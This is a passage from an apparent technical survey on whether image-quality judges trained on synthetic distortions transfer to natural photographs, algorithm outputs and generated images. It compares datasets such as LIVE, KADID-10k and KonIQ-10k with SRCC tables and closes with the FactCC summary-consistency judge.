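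Ghadiyaram and Bovik computed this number for four images. It was 2.09 for a clean picture from LIVE, 1.12 for the same picture with JPEG2000 compression, and 3.02 for the picture with white noise. A photograph from LIVE Challenge that was both blurred and noisy had a value of 2.12, so by this measure it was almost the same as the clean picture. The effects of the blur and noise probably partly cancelled, since compression lowered the number in LIVE and noise raised it.

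The four images are typical of their collections. In LIVE, most images with good ratings have a value near 2 and those with poor ratings have other values, so a regression can easily learn to predict the rating from the value. In LIVE Challenge, even photographs with very poor ratings often have values near 2. The term $\lambda$ in the domain adaptation bound would therefore be large for a judge that relied on this number alone, because a value near 2 indicates a good rating in the source but could occur with any rating in the target.

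FRIQUEE computes 564 numbers per image. It takes similar statistics from brightness and from colour channels, including some modelled on the eye's cone cells. It also uses the map of local contrast $\sigma$, which most earlier models used only as a divisor. For the blurred and noisy photograph, whose damage was not detectable from brightness alone, the histograms of a yellow colour channel and of a filtered contrast map differed visibly from those of the clean picture.

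FRIQUEE includes C-DIIVINE's features and adds others. C-DIIVINE scores 0.63 and FRIQUEE 0.66 when trained on photographs, but 0.46 and 0.63 when trained on LIVE. The extra features therefore helped transfer much more than ordinary accuracy. This may be because a regression with many partly redundant cues depends less on the few whose meaning changes between the two collections.

The drop of 0.03 is probably a best case. The regression in the transfer test was trained only on LIVE, but FRIQUEE's designers had already seen LIVE Challenge when they chose the model's features, and they used its photographs to illustrate which statistics reveal damage. Someone who must build a judge before seeing any natural failures doesn't have that advantage.

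### Training on photographs

LIVE Challenge was small for training neural networks. For *KonIQ-10k*, Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019) assembled 10,073 photographs and collected 1.2 million ratings of them from 1,459 crowd workers, or about 120 per photograph. They selected the photographs in several steps from roughly ten million entries in a public multimedia collection. In the main step, they chose pictures so that brightness, colourfulness, contrast, sharpness and several other properties were each spread about evenly across their range.

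The distortions in KonIQ-10k are authentic, but their proportions differ from those in ordinary uploads. Hosu and colleagues sampled evenly across properties such as brightness and sharpness, which gave them more very dark or very blurred pictures than random sampling would have. But they had first removed every picture more than three standard deviations from the average on any property, and they later removed heavily underexposed ones by hand. A judge's score on KonIQ-10k therefore doesn't estimate how the judge would do on a random upload.

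Hosu and colleagues trained older models on KonIQ-10k and tested them on LIVE Challenge, both of which contain photographs without synthetic distortions. Comparing their results with the 2016 results helps separate the effect of training on synthetic distortions from the effect of testing on a different collection from the one used for training. All figures in this table are SRCC on LIVE Challenge.

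| Model | Trained on LIVE (synthetic) | Trained on KonIQ-10k (photographs) | Trained on LIVE Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| DIIVINE | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| BLIINDS-II | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

BRISQUE does nearly as well when trained on photographs from another collection as when trained on photographs from the one it is tested on, so its low figure of 0.27 seems to come from the synthetic training. That explanation doesn't apply to every model. BLIINDS-II does just as badly after training on KonIQ-10k as after training on LIVE, so its problem isn't specific to synthetic distortions. DIIVINE falls between the two. The comparison is imperfect because the first and third columns come from one paper and the second from another, and because KonIQ-10k supplied about 7,000 training images, while LIVE has 779.

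Hosu and colleagues' network, KonCept512, scored 0.921 on KonIQ-10k photographs held out from training and 0.825 on LIVE Challenge. They suspect that part of the drop comes from how the images were prepared. Some LIVE Challenge images look stretched because they were rescaled unevenly, whereas KonIQ-10k images were cropped to keep their proportions, so the network's training data would have included few stretched images.

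### The gap in the other direction

A judge trained on photographs does not handle synthetic distortions easily, so they are not simply a poorer version of real ones. Zhang and colleagues tested two published versions of the DB-CNN network, one trained on TID2013 and the other on LIVE Challenge. TID2013 is the synthetic collection used in the RankIQA experiments, and it has 24 kinds of distortion. CSIQ is a synthetic collection with six kinds, and BID contains 586 photographs, many of them blurred.

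| Tested on | DB-CNN trained on TID2013 (synthetic) | DB-CNN trained on LIVE Challenge (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| LIVE (synthetic) | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| CSIQ (synthetic) | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| TID2013 (synthetic) | training data | 0.40 |
| BID (photographs) | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| KonIQ-10k (photographs) | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| LIVE Challenge (photographs) | 0.41 | training data |

Each version does best on its own kind of material. The version trained on photographs loses little on LIVE and CSIQ, which contain only a few common distortions, but drops to 0.40 on TID2013. Another network, PQR, shows the same pattern after training on KonIQ-10k, scoring 0.77 on LIVE Challenge, 0.73 on LIVE and 0.53 on TID2013.

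This bears on the ranking question, since a judge that is good at natural failures can look mediocre on a synthetic benchmark, especially one with many unusual kinds of damage. In this table, CSIQ would choose the version trained on TID2013, and both BID and KonIQ-10k would choose the other one. (DB-CNN isn't an entirely clean case, because it combines one set of features sensitive to synthetic distortions with another sensitive to real ones, whatever its final training data.)

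One result from the same experiments is awkward for synthetic training. Zhang and colleagues compared four judges trained on synthetic distortions with NIQE, a model that never trains on damaged images or human ratings. NIQE learns the statistics of clean pictures and measures how far a new picture departs from them.

| Model | Learned from | BID | LIVE Challenge | KonIQ-10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
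| NIQE | clean pictures only | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| DB-CNN | TID2013 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| MEON | LIVE | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| deepIQA | TID2013 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| dipIQ | rankings of synthetic distortions | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

On photographs, none of the four beat NIQE, a model trained without any distorted images. dipIQ, which scored 0.94 on LIVE, could not rank the photographs in BID by quality. On synthetic distortions, models trained on corruptions can do better than NIQE. On CSIQ, for example, MEON scored 0.73 and NIQE 0.63. These models therefore learned something from the corruptions, but it helped little on photographs.

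### Outputs of algorithms

When an algorithm restores or generates a picture, it can introduce defects that don't come from the camera or the photographer. These defects are the closest equivalent in image research to errors in a language model's answers. *PIPAL* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) collected 29,000 altered images by making 116 versions of each of 250 small patches cut from high-quality pictures. Many of the versions were produced by denoising or by super-resolution, in which an algorithm enlarges a small picture and has to invent the missing detail. Others have conventional distortions, included for comparison.

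The most troublesome outputs come from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network is trained to distinguish real pictures from generated ones, and another is trained to generate pictures that the first classifies as real. A super-resolution GAN fills in fur, grass or brickwork that looks right but differs from the original in its fine details. PIPAL, the first image quality dataset to include GAN outputs, has outputs from 19 GAN-based algorithms.

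To rate the images, Gu and colleagues borrowed the Elo system from chess. A viewer chooses the better of two versions, and the winner takes points from the loser. If the versions have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that a viewer will prefer A is

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points thus means a 76% chance of being preferred. The final ratings rest on 1.13 million such choices.

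Gu and colleagues then checked 23 existing quality measures against the ratings. Most of these are full-reference measures, which compare a picture with its original. Nearly all did much worse on the GAN outputs than on those of ordinary super-resolution networks. SSIM, one of the most widely used measures, had an SRCC of 0.69 on the ordinary networks and 0.34 on the GANs. IFC was the best of the 23 on the ordinary networks, at 0.82, so a developer who chose a measure by its record on earlier algorithms could easily have chosen it. On the GANs, it fell to 0.32 and seventeenth place. PieAPP, a learned measure and the best overall, fell from 0.81 to 0.55.

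The reason lies in how these measures compare pictures. The simplest, PSNR, depends only on the average squared difference between corresponding pixels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{average squared difference}}$$

Suppose an original image has black and white stripes one pixel wide, and an algorithm reproduces them perfectly but one pixel too far to the left. Every pixel is now wrong by the maximum of 255, so PSNR is 0 dB. A flat grey square loses the stripes altogether but gets a higher PSNR, 6 dB, because each pixel is wrong by only half as much. Viewers would choose the shifted stripes. GAN texture resembles the shifted stripes, and the blurrier output of a network that minimises pixel error resembles the grey square.

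Real algorithms show the same reversal. RCAN, an ordinary network, has a higher PSNR than the GAN-based ESRGAN (25.2 against 22.5). But ESRGAN has a higher average rating (1534 against 1455), a lead that corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons between the two.

Gu and colleagues support this account with two further results. They found that FSIMc, a relative of SSIM, did about as badly on slightly warped pictures (0.31) as on GAN outputs (0.41), though warping involves no generated texture. They also altered the network behind the learned measure LPIPS to make it less sensitive to small shifts, which raised its SRCC on GAN outputs from 0.49 to 0.51. Misalignment is therefore part of the problem, but the small gain leaves most of it unexplained.

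### KADID-10k as training data

KADID-10k, from 2019, was made partly because the older collections were narrow. It has nearly three times as many clean pictures as LIVE and five times as many kinds of distortion, so one might expect judges trained on it to transfer better.

Li and colleagues (2024) reported LIVE Challenge scores for several models trained on KADID. BRISQUE scored 0.24, no better than the 0.27 it had scored eight years earlier after training on LIVE. DB-CNN scored 0.27, and RankIQA and a newer network, HyperIQA, both scored 0.49. ResNet-50, a standard image network, had the best plain result at 0.56.

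KADID-10k, a dataset of artificially distorted images, allows a fairer comparison with ordinary photographs than older synthetic datasets do. It is almost the same size as KonIQ-10k, which contains ordinary photographs, and both have human ratings for every image.

| Training data | Images | SRCC on LIVE Challenge | SRCC on KonIQ-10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| KADID-10k (synthetic) | 10,125 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
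| KonIQ-10k (photographs) | 10,073 | 0.80 | training data |
| LIVE Challenge (photographs) | 1,162 | training data | 0.71 |

With equal numbers of training images, models trained on photographs scored 0.80 and those trained on synthetic distortions scored 0.56. Training on LIVE Challenge also prepared models for KonIQ-10k better than training on KADID-10k, which is nine times the size of LIVE Challenge. The number of different scenes might explain the gap, since KADID-10k repeats 81 scenes, whereas nearly every picture in KonIQ-10k shows a different one. The number of images and a lack of human labels cannot explain it.

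Li and colleagues also tested the KADID-trained ResNet-50 on six types of algorithm output from PIPAL. Its average SRCC was 0.43, compared with 0.47 for their own method, DGQA. The ResNet-50 scored highest on denoising (0.57) and lowest (0.16) on super-resolution with a "kernel mismatch", where the algorithm assumed the wrong kind of blur in its input.

That lowest figure should be treated with some caution, because GAN-based super-resolution scored 0.49 in the same table, the second best of the six, although the accompanying text calls it very challenging. A row may be mislabelled, or blind judges may really differ from the full-reference measures that had performed poorly on GAN images.

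The averages are also hard to compare with those on photographs, because PIPAL's viewers chose the version closer to the original, which a blind judge doesn't have. If a GAN generates beautiful but incorrect brickwork, a blind judge cannot detect the error, so some of its disagreement with the human scores is unavoidable. NIQE scored 0.46 on LIVE Challenge but 0.02 on PIPAL's GAN outputs.

Images generated from scratch have no original to compare against, and a reviewer usually wants to know what is wrong as well as how bad the image looks. *SalArt-VQA* (June 2026) tests whether models can notice an artifact in a generated image and answer four questions about it. The best model flagged 99.37% of the images with artifacts, but it answered all four questions correctly on only 53.26%. Requiring four correct answers is a strict standard. If the questions were equally hard and independent, 53%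 would correspond to about 85% on each. Still, a model may flag nearly every faulty image for the wrong reasons, and its flag rate on faulty images doesn't show how many good images it would flag too.

### What else changes between collections

Besides the distortions, the pictures and the raters also change between LIVE and LIVE Challenge.

*The New Frontier of Quality Evaluation for Visual Sensors* (2026) explains that viewers may judge the same level of distortion differently depending on the scene and its textures. Noise that stands out against a clear sky can be invisible against gravel. A quality model trained on 29 scenes has few examples from which to learn this.

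Raters can differ too. Hosu and colleagues had 11 freelance photographers rate some of the same pictures as the crowd. For 73% of 187 pictures, the two groups' average ratings agreed within the photographers' margin of error. Many of the disagreements involved pictures with a sharp subject and a blurred background, which the crowd marked down and the photographers saw as an artistic effect. A judge trained on one group's ratings will score lower when tested against the other's, even though neither group is wrong.

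The published results offer a rough control. The DB-CNN trained on TID2013 scored 0.82 on CSIQ, which has different pictures and raters. It scored between 0.41 and 0.52 on the three sets of photographs. Changing the pictures and raters therefore need not lower the score much if the distortions stay familiar. This suggests that the distortions are the main cause of the larger drop, but the evidence is not conclusive because the photographs also vary far more in content than the pictures in CSIQ.

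A cleaner experiment would hold the scenes and the raters fixed. Hosu and colleagues mention an earlier collection, CID2013, for which 79 cameras captured the same eight scenes. If researchers added synthetic distortions to the best shot of each scene and had the same people rate all the images together, only the source of the damage would differ. They would need many more than eight scenes, though, and Hosu and colleagues considered the method too slow and expensive for a large collection.

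Published scores for the same model also differ. NIQE doesn't learn from human ratings, so it should score about the same in every paper. On LIVE Challenge, however, Ghadiyaram and Bovik reported 0.42 for it, Zhang and colleagues 0.46, and Li and colleagues 0.30, a figure they had taken from another paper. For HyperIQA trained on KADID-10k, Li and colleagues reported 0.49 from that paper and 0.56 from running the original code themselves. The choice of test images can also change the score within a single paper. Zhang and colleagues reported that DB-CNN trained on LIVE Challenge scored 0.76 on random fifths of BID and 0.83 on the whole set.

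Differences of 0.05 or even 0.1 between figures from separate papers are therefore weak evidence that one judge transfers better than another. The drop in BRISQUE's score from 0.58 to 0.27 is much larger, and both figures come from the same researchers, who used the same features and test photographs.

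## Experiments on what improves transfer in image quality models

Several groups have run narrower experiments than these comparisons between whole collections, changing only one part of the training.

### Choosing the corruptions

Li and colleagues trained the same network separately on LIVE and on the more varied KADID-10k, and the KADID-10k version did worse on LIVE Challenge. They suspected negative transfer, in which extra training data makes a judge worse on its target, because some of KADID-10k's 25 distortions don't resemble anything a phone camera produces. They built DGQA to leave those distortions out.

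The method starts with a classifier that identifies the distortion in a picture. Li and colleagues trained it on the 700,000 unrated companion images to KADID-10k, which have the same 25 distortions. They then ran it on the target photographs, which don't need ratings for this step. For each photograph, the classifier gives each distortion a probability, and the 25 probabilities add up to 1. They averaged each distortion's probability over all the photographs and kept every distortion with an average above 1/25, the value each would have if all 25 were equally likely.

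For LIVE Challenge, six distortions passed: Gaussian blur, motion blur, JPEG compression, darkening, contrast change and uniform brightness shift. That left 2,430 of the 10,125 images. Li and colleagues compared the full and reduced sets on three networks. One of them, StyleAM, also trains its features to be similar for synthetic and target images.

| Network | LIVE Challenge, all 25 types | LIVE Challenge, selected types | KonIQ-10k, all 25 types | KonIQ-10k, selected types |
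|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.625 | 0.681 |
| HyperIQA | 0.563 | 0.694 | 0.624 | 0.685 |
| StyleAM | 0.517 | 0.669 | 0.705 | 0.709 |

Discarding three quarters of the training images raised ResNet-50's SRCC on LIVE Challenge by 0.13, from a baseline of 0.565. People had rated all the images, so the gain didn't come from cleaning up machine-made labels. Training on more kinds of corruption can make a judge worse. The same network reaches 0.800 after training on the photographs of KonIQ-10k, so selecting images closed a little over half of the gap.

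The gain was smaller on KonIQ-10k and almost zero for StyleAM, which already scored 0.705 there with all 25 distortion types. Selecting distortions and aligning features may therefore partly solve the same problem. But on LIVE Challenge, StyleAM with all 25 types did worse than the plain ResNet-50.

Li and colleagues report no control with six randomly chosen distortions, so their experiment shows that these six beat all 25, but not that resemblance to the target is the best way to choose. A second experiment slightly supports choosing by resemblance. They built up a set of distortions step by step, guided by the score on the target's human ratings. The best set for LIVE Challenge scored 0.713, not much above the 0.696 that DGQA reached without those ratings, and four of its six distortions were also in DGQA's set.

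One of the other two corruptions moves small patches of the picture to nearby places, which no camera does. The classifier rejected it for all nine target sets that Li and colleagues tried, but the search guided by ratings picked it for both LIVE Challenge and KonIQ-10k. A corruption can apparently help without looking like a natural failure. This one may help because it damages the frame unevenly, as many camera faults do, but nobody has tested that.

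The network scored 0.726 on KonIQ-10k after training on the set of corruptions chosen with the help of ratings, and 0.707 after training on the 1,162 photographs of LIVE Challenge. Well-chosen corruptions can therefore match a small set of real photographs. But 0.726 is optimistic, because the search for those corruptions used ratings of the same pictures used for testing.

Another limit of DGQA is that it can rank corruptions but can't show when all of them are unsuitable. Its probabilities always add up to 1, so some distortions will pass the threshold even if the target resembles none of the 25. On the lowest-scoring type of algorithm output in PIPAL, the SRCC after selection was 0.16.

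### Combining corruptions

Photographs often have several distortions at once, whereas each KADID-10k image has one. Wang and colleagues measured how much this difference matters. They made copies of 4,744 clean pictures and applied one to four distortions to each copy, in random order. They used ten distortions that imitate common camera faults, such as motion blur, sensor noise, overexposure and vignetting (dark corners). About 40% of the copies had one distortion and 10% had four.

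Six full-reference measures, rather than human raters, each labeled the better picture in a pair by comparing both with their clean originals. A pair could combine different distortions and even different scenes, so the network also learned comparisons that RankIQA's ranking stage leaves out. All six measures agreed on roughly 80% of about 427,000 pairs. During training, the network also estimated how reliable each measure was. In a last stage, Wang and colleagues used unrated photographs from a target collection to train the network to represent synthetic and real pictures similarly.

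For the control, they repeated everything with single distortions only. SPAQ, one of their two targets, contains 11,125 photographs from 66 smartphones.

| Training images | Unrated target photographs | LIVE (synthetic) | KonIQ-10k | SPAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single distortions | KonIQ-10k | 0.905 | 0.640 | 0.753 |
| Chains of distortions | KonIQ-10k | 0.907 | 0.717 | 0.826 |
| Single distortions | SPAQ | 0.912 | 0.631 | 0.749 |
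| Chains of distortions | SPAQ | 0.920 | 0.712 | 0.838 |

The chains raised SRCC by 0.07 to 0.09 on photographs but by less than 0.01 on LIVE, so a developer who tested only on LIVE would have seen little reason to use them.

It isn't clear why chains of distortions help. They look more like camera damage, but they also fill in the gaps between the separate kinds of distortion, and the experiment doesn't separate these two possible explanations.

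The chain-trained network also did well without the alignment stage, scoring 0.634 on KonIQ-10k and 0.807 on SPAQ. NIQE, which the older corruption-trained judges had failed to beat on photographs, scored 0.530 and 0.703. Better corruptions and labels seem to have helped.

The number of measures used to produce the labels also mattered, at least on KonIQ-10k. The network aligned to KonIQ-10k scored 0.657 on that dataset with one measure and 0.717 with six. On SPAQ, the same network's scores differed by only 0.005. These labels can be only as good as the measures that produce them, and PIPAL showed that such measures can do badly on the outputs of newer algorithms. The labels are a reasonable choice for blur and noise, but a poor one for invented texture.

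### Adding pictures and removing copies

After their work on DGQA, Li and colleagues tried to break up the clumps in the features of networks trained on KADID-10k. They found the same clumps with two other kinds of network, and again when they trained on TID2013, so the data is probably the cause. Their method, SynDR-IQA, has two steps.

In the first step, which adds originals, Li and colleagues drew as many candidate pictures as there were training originals. They accepted a candidate only if it was unlike every existing original and every picture already added, but still within the range of the collection. They distorted each new picture at strengths 1, 3 and 5. To label each distorted copy, they found up to five existing originals that most resembled the new picture and averaged the human ratings of those originals' copies with the same distortion at the same strength.

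Borrowing ratings this way assumes that the same distortion degrades similar pictures equally, but the selection rule favours pictures unlike the existing ones. Noise over a new picture of gravel, for example, may get the rating that people gave to noise over a clear sky.

The second step removes redundant images. Before each round of training, it links images with similar features and ratings, then deletes half of any large group of linked images. Li and colleagues tested the steps separately and together, starting from the distortions that DGQA had selected.

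| New originals | Copies removed? | LIVE Challenge | KonIQ-10k | BID | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.696 | 0.681 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| None | yes | 0.696 | 0.689 | 0.779 | 0.721 |
| All candidates | no | 0.690 | 0.711 | 0.768 | 0.723 |
| All candidates | yes | 0.710 | 0.711 | 0.778 | 0.733 |
| Accepted candidates | no | 0.722 | 0.712 | 0.782 | 0.739 |
| Accepted candidates | yes | 0.713 | 0.727 | 0.788 | 0.743 |

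Most of the rise from 0.716 to 0.743 comes from the accepted candidates, which add 0.023 on their own. Using every candidate doubles the number of originals but adds only 0.007, much less than expected from the group's error bound.

The evidence for removing copies is weak. Once the new originals are added, removing copies raises the average score from 0.739 to 0.743 and lowers the score on LIVE Challenge. The result also depends on three thresholds. The 0.743 comes from the published settings, and the eight others that Li and colleagues tried averaged between 0.728 and 0.739. Most settings therefore made the judge slightly worse than skipping the step, and the small gain may come from picking the best of nine settings.

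When Li and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with other networks, the full method's average gain ranged from 0.020 to 0.072, so the results are better evidence that the method helps than of how much it helps.

Even with both steps, SynDR-IQA does far better on familiar synthetic distortions than on photographs. It scored 0.93 on LIVE when trained on all 25 types, and 0.71 on LIVE Challenge when trained on selected types. The plain ResNet-50 offers a closer comparison because it was trained on all 25 types for both tests. It scored 0.92 on LIVE and, in the group's earlier paper, 0.565 on LIVE Challenge. SynDR-IQA scored only 0.71 on TID2013, which is also synthetic. LIVE is easy for these networks largely because most of its five distortions are also in KADID-10k.

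### How much of the network to retrain

Most judges start from a network already trained on another task, usually classifying photographs. The designer can then retrain the whole network on corruptions, or keep its features fixed and train only a small part on top. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) compared these options for LPIPS, a full-reference judge, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*.

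Participants compared a small patch from a photograph with two altered versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. The training set contained about 151,000 of these comparisons. Its alterations were ordinary distortions such as blur and compression, pairs of these applied in sequence, and the outputs of 96 small networks trained briefly so that they would leave typical artifacts. The main test used the outputs of real algorithms that enlarge pictures, remove blur from video, add colour or generate in-between video frames.

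LPIPS passes the original and the altered patch through a network and compares the two sets of features. If $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the values of feature $c$ in the two patches, the distance is

$$d = \sum_c w_c^2\,\overline{(a_c - b_c)^2}$$

where the bar means an average over all positions in the patch. In the untouched version every weight $w_c$ is 1. In the linear version, training sets the weights but can't change the features. For VGG, one of three networks they tried, that means learning 1,472 numbers. A third version retrains the whole network, and a fourth starts from random values and learns everything from the comparisons.

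The score is the share of human choices that a judge agrees with. If four of five people choose the left patch, a judge that also chooses it gets 80% for that item. People disagree, so a typical person would score 82.6% on the distortions and 69.5% on the real algorithms.

| Agreement with people (%) | SqueezeNet, distortions | SqueezeNet, real algorithms | AlexNet, distortions | AlexNet, real algorithms | VGG, distortions | VGG, real algorithms |
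|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched features | 78.0 | 64.0 | 76.8 | 65.0 | 75.7 | 62.6 |
| Linear layer only | 79.8 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 65.3 | 79.4 | 64.1 |
| Whole network retrained | 80.0 | 64.5 | 80.6 | 64.3 | 81.4 | 64.0 |
| Trained from random values | 79.0 | 64.3 | 80.2 | 65.2 | 80.8 | 64.6 |

For every network, retraining all the layers gave the best score on distortions. On the outputs of real algorithms, it scored lower than training only the linear layer, which improved on the untouched features by 0.3 to 1.5 points. The gap between the two methods was largest for AlexNet, where full retraining scored below the untouched features. For VGG, the gap was 0.1 points, too small to be meaningful.

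The likely reason is that full retraining lets a network learn features specific to the distortions in its training data, whereas a linear layer can only use features learned for another task. The last row complicates this explanation. Networks that started from random values, and so learned only from corruptions, did about as well on real algorithms as those with a linear layer, so pretraining wasn't necessary with this many comparisons.

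The table also shows that corruptions were not good enough to choose between versions of LPIPS. The fully retrained VGG ranks first of the twelve versions on distortions but ties for tenth on real algorithms, and the SRCC between the two rankings is about 0.1. Some of this disagreement is noise, since the versions differ by less than three points on real algorithms. Larger differences do carry over, and corruptions were good enough to show that deep features beat the old formula SSIM. SSIM scored 69.7% on distortions and 59.8% on real algorithms, below all twelve versions on both.

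### Starting from a vision-language model

Changing the pretraining doesn't always improve transfer. In the SynDR-IQA experiments, Li and colleagues started the same network from either ordinary training on photograph categories or CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. With DGQA's selected distortions, the category version averaged 0.716 on the three photograph collections and the CLIP version averaged 0.681. Li and colleagues suggest that learning what a picture shows leaves CLIP less sensitive to fine visual detail.

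Larger vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in text, have done much better. In *VisualQuality-R1*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model of this type, on KADID-10k and its human ratings. The model writes a short assessment of a picture and then scores it from 1 to 5.

The training uses reinforcement learning, so the model produces its own answers and learns from a reward. It scores each picture six times. Take one of its scores for picture A, $q_k(A)$, and its average score for picture B, $\bar q(B)$. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the implied probability that A is better is

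$$p_k = \Phi\left(\frac{q_k(A) - \bar q(B)}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the variances of the six scores for each picture and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people rated A higher, the reward is $\sqrt{p_k}$. If they rated B higher, it is $\sqrt{1-p_k}$.

Suppose people preferred A, the scores for B average 3, and both variances are 0.5. A score of 4 for A gives $p_k$ = 0.84 and a reward of 0.92. A score of 2 gives $p_k$ = 0.16 and a reward of 0.40. The method averages this reward over all the other pictures in the batch, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. As in RankIQA's first stage, only the order matters, so collections with different rating scales can be combined without rescaling.

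Wu and colleagues tested the result on eight collections, four of ordinary photographs and four of pictures that algorithms had processed or generated. In the table, UNIQUE, which was also trained on KADID-10k, is the best of the earlier neural networks without a language component.

| Test set | UNIQUE | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no quality training | VisualQuality-R1, KADID-10k | VisualQuality-R1, KADID-10k and SPAQ |
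|---|---|---|---|---|
| BID | 0.412 | 0.711 | 0.790 | 0.811 |
| LIVE Challenge | 0.470 | 0.733 | 0.750 | 0.811 |
| KonIQ-10k | 0.649 | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| SPAQ | 0.751 | 0.848 | 0.875 | 0.913 |
| Deblurred pictures | 0.669 | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.845 |
| Enlarged pictures | 0.649 | 0.603 | 0.756 | 0.752 |
| Dehazed pictures | 0.577 | 0.458 | 0.598 | 0.588 |
| Generated pictures | 0.608 | 0.735 | 0.775 | 0.754 |
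| Average | 0.598 | 0.708 | 0.777 | 0.791 |

VisualQuality-R1, trained only on the synthetic distortions in KADID-10k, averaged 0.777 on datasets it had not seen. Its base model averaged 0.708 without any quality training, so training on KADID-10k added 0.069. The base model accounts for the other 0.110 of VisualQuality-R1's 0.179 lead over UNIQUE.

The amount that training on corruptions adds varies a great deal between collections. On LIVE Challenge it added only 0.017. The base model scored 0.733 there without that training, slightly more than the 0.713 of SynDR-IQA, which chooses its distortions and pictures carefully. A difference of 0.02 between papers proves little, but it is striking that the base model does as well as SynDR-IQA. The training added about 0.15 on enlarged pictures and 0.14 on dehazed ones. These are the two collections on which the base model did worse than UNIQUE,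 so the training seems to have added something the base model lacked.

Wu and colleagues give the example of an enlarged picture with subtle artifacts. The base model generated text praising the picture's clear details and gave it a score of 4.80. After training, the model's text mentioned a possible filter and a surreal look, and the score fell to 3.00.

Some of the 0.069 may have little to do with corruptions. The training also gives the model practice at turning an impression into a consistent score, and any rated pictures might have provided that practice. Wu and colleagues don't report a run on photographs alone with the same number of images and the same reward, which would help separate the two effects. They did vary the details of the reward, but the average stayed between 0.770 and 0.777.

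How the model is trained matters more. Q-Align, a vision-language judge trained on KADID-10k to reproduce human quality levels directly, averaged 0.632, less than Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no quality training. Q-Align uses a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it shows that training on corruptions doesn't guarantee a better judge than a good general model.

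The last column shows the results of adding photographs to the corruptions in training. The average rises from 0.777 to 0.791, but this overstates the improvement because SPAQ is now used for training as well as testing. The average over the other seven collections rises from 0.762 to 0.774. LIVE Challenge gains the most, at 0.061. Scores fall by 0.021 on generated pictures and slightly on enlarged and dehazed pictures. Algorithms made these pictures, so photographs don't match them as training data, even though photographs are real.

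Q-Insight is a similar judge, but it learns to match the ratings themselves rather than their order. With the same addition, its score on generated pictures fell from 0.749 to 0.657. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the two rating scales, which simple rescaling didn't fix.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *Multi-Granularity Reasoning for Image Quality Assessment via Attribute-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Rank*. Their model, MG-IQA, scores sharpness, colour, noise and composition before giving an overall score. Trained on KADID-10k, it averaged 0.798, compared with 0.777 for VisualQuality-R1.

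But MG-IQA also has a first training stage that VisualQuality-R1 lacks, in which it learns from about 5,000 assessments that a stronger model wrote for pictures with known ratings. It averaged 0.771 without this stage and 0.779 without the separate attributes. Neither addition on its own did much better than VisualQuality-R1, so at least part of the gain depends on the stronger model's assessments and not on the corruptions.

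The baseline scores also differ between papers. Chen and colleagues list VisualQuality-R1 at 0.810 on LIVE Challenge, but its own paper reports 0.750. For MUSIQ, an older network also trained on KADID-10k, they list 0.742, while Wu and colleagues list 0.284. These gaps are far larger than MG-IQA's lead, so the models need to be rerun under one set-up before anyone relies on that lead.

### Generated corruptions and real labels

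Diffusion models can make corruptions that look less artificial than those made by filters. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps, settling the broad layout early and the fine detail late. *FoMo* (Lew, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used this order to produce labeled altered pictures.

They take a picture $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

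The diffusion model then cleans up the mixture. A small $t$ preserves most of the original, so the model regenerates only fine detail, while a large $t$ preserves only the rough layout. $t$ also serves as the label for how far the new picture is from the original. Half of the 480,000 pairs made this way come from real photographs and half from generated pictures.

Unlike the distortion settings in RankIQA, these labels are meant to be comparable across different originals. Lew and colleagues had 30 participants rank five variants of the same picture, and the rankings had a rank correlation of 0.970 with the labels. In a harder test, 28 participants saw two pairs made from different originals and chose the pair whose pictures were more alike. They agreed with the labels 90.2% of the time. Agreement was 64.3% when the two labels were no more than ten of the model's 50 steps apart, and 99.8%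 when they were more than 40 steps apart.

Lew and colleagues report that full-reference judges trained on these pairs beat judges trained on human-labelled collections, including KADID-10k, on several benchmarks. For most of the judges, they froze the pretrained features and trained only the part on top. This approach had transferred best in the LPIPS experiments with pretrained networks.

However, the label measures distance from the original, not damage. If the diffusion model replaces one convincing brick wall with another, the new picture may differ greatly from the original but be just as good. Such labels suit a full-reference judge, but a blind judge trained on them would learn to give good pictures low scores. FoMo therefore solves the labelling problem for picture restoration, where an original exists, but not for photographs or images generated from scratch.

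Collecting real labels may also be cheaper than the argument for synthetic corruptions assumes. *ArtifactLens* (February 2026) needs only a few hundred labels for each type of artifact, whereas KADID-10k took about 300,000 ratings. A small team could collect a few hundred, provided it already knows which types of artifact to look for and can find enough examples of the rare ones.

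## Injected and natural errors in summaries and translations

Comparing natural errors with training corruptions is easier in summaries than in photographs, because a researcher can read the error, name what went wrong, and see whether the corruptions contain anything like it.

### FactCC

Before writing the edit rules for their summary judge, FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues studied the output of current summarisers and found that most errors involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns. They then ran the rules over sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles, which gave 1,003,355 training examples, half of them inconsistent. They also repeated or dropped random words in the examples so that FactCC would learn to tolerate the clumsy wording of machine-written text instead of flagging it.

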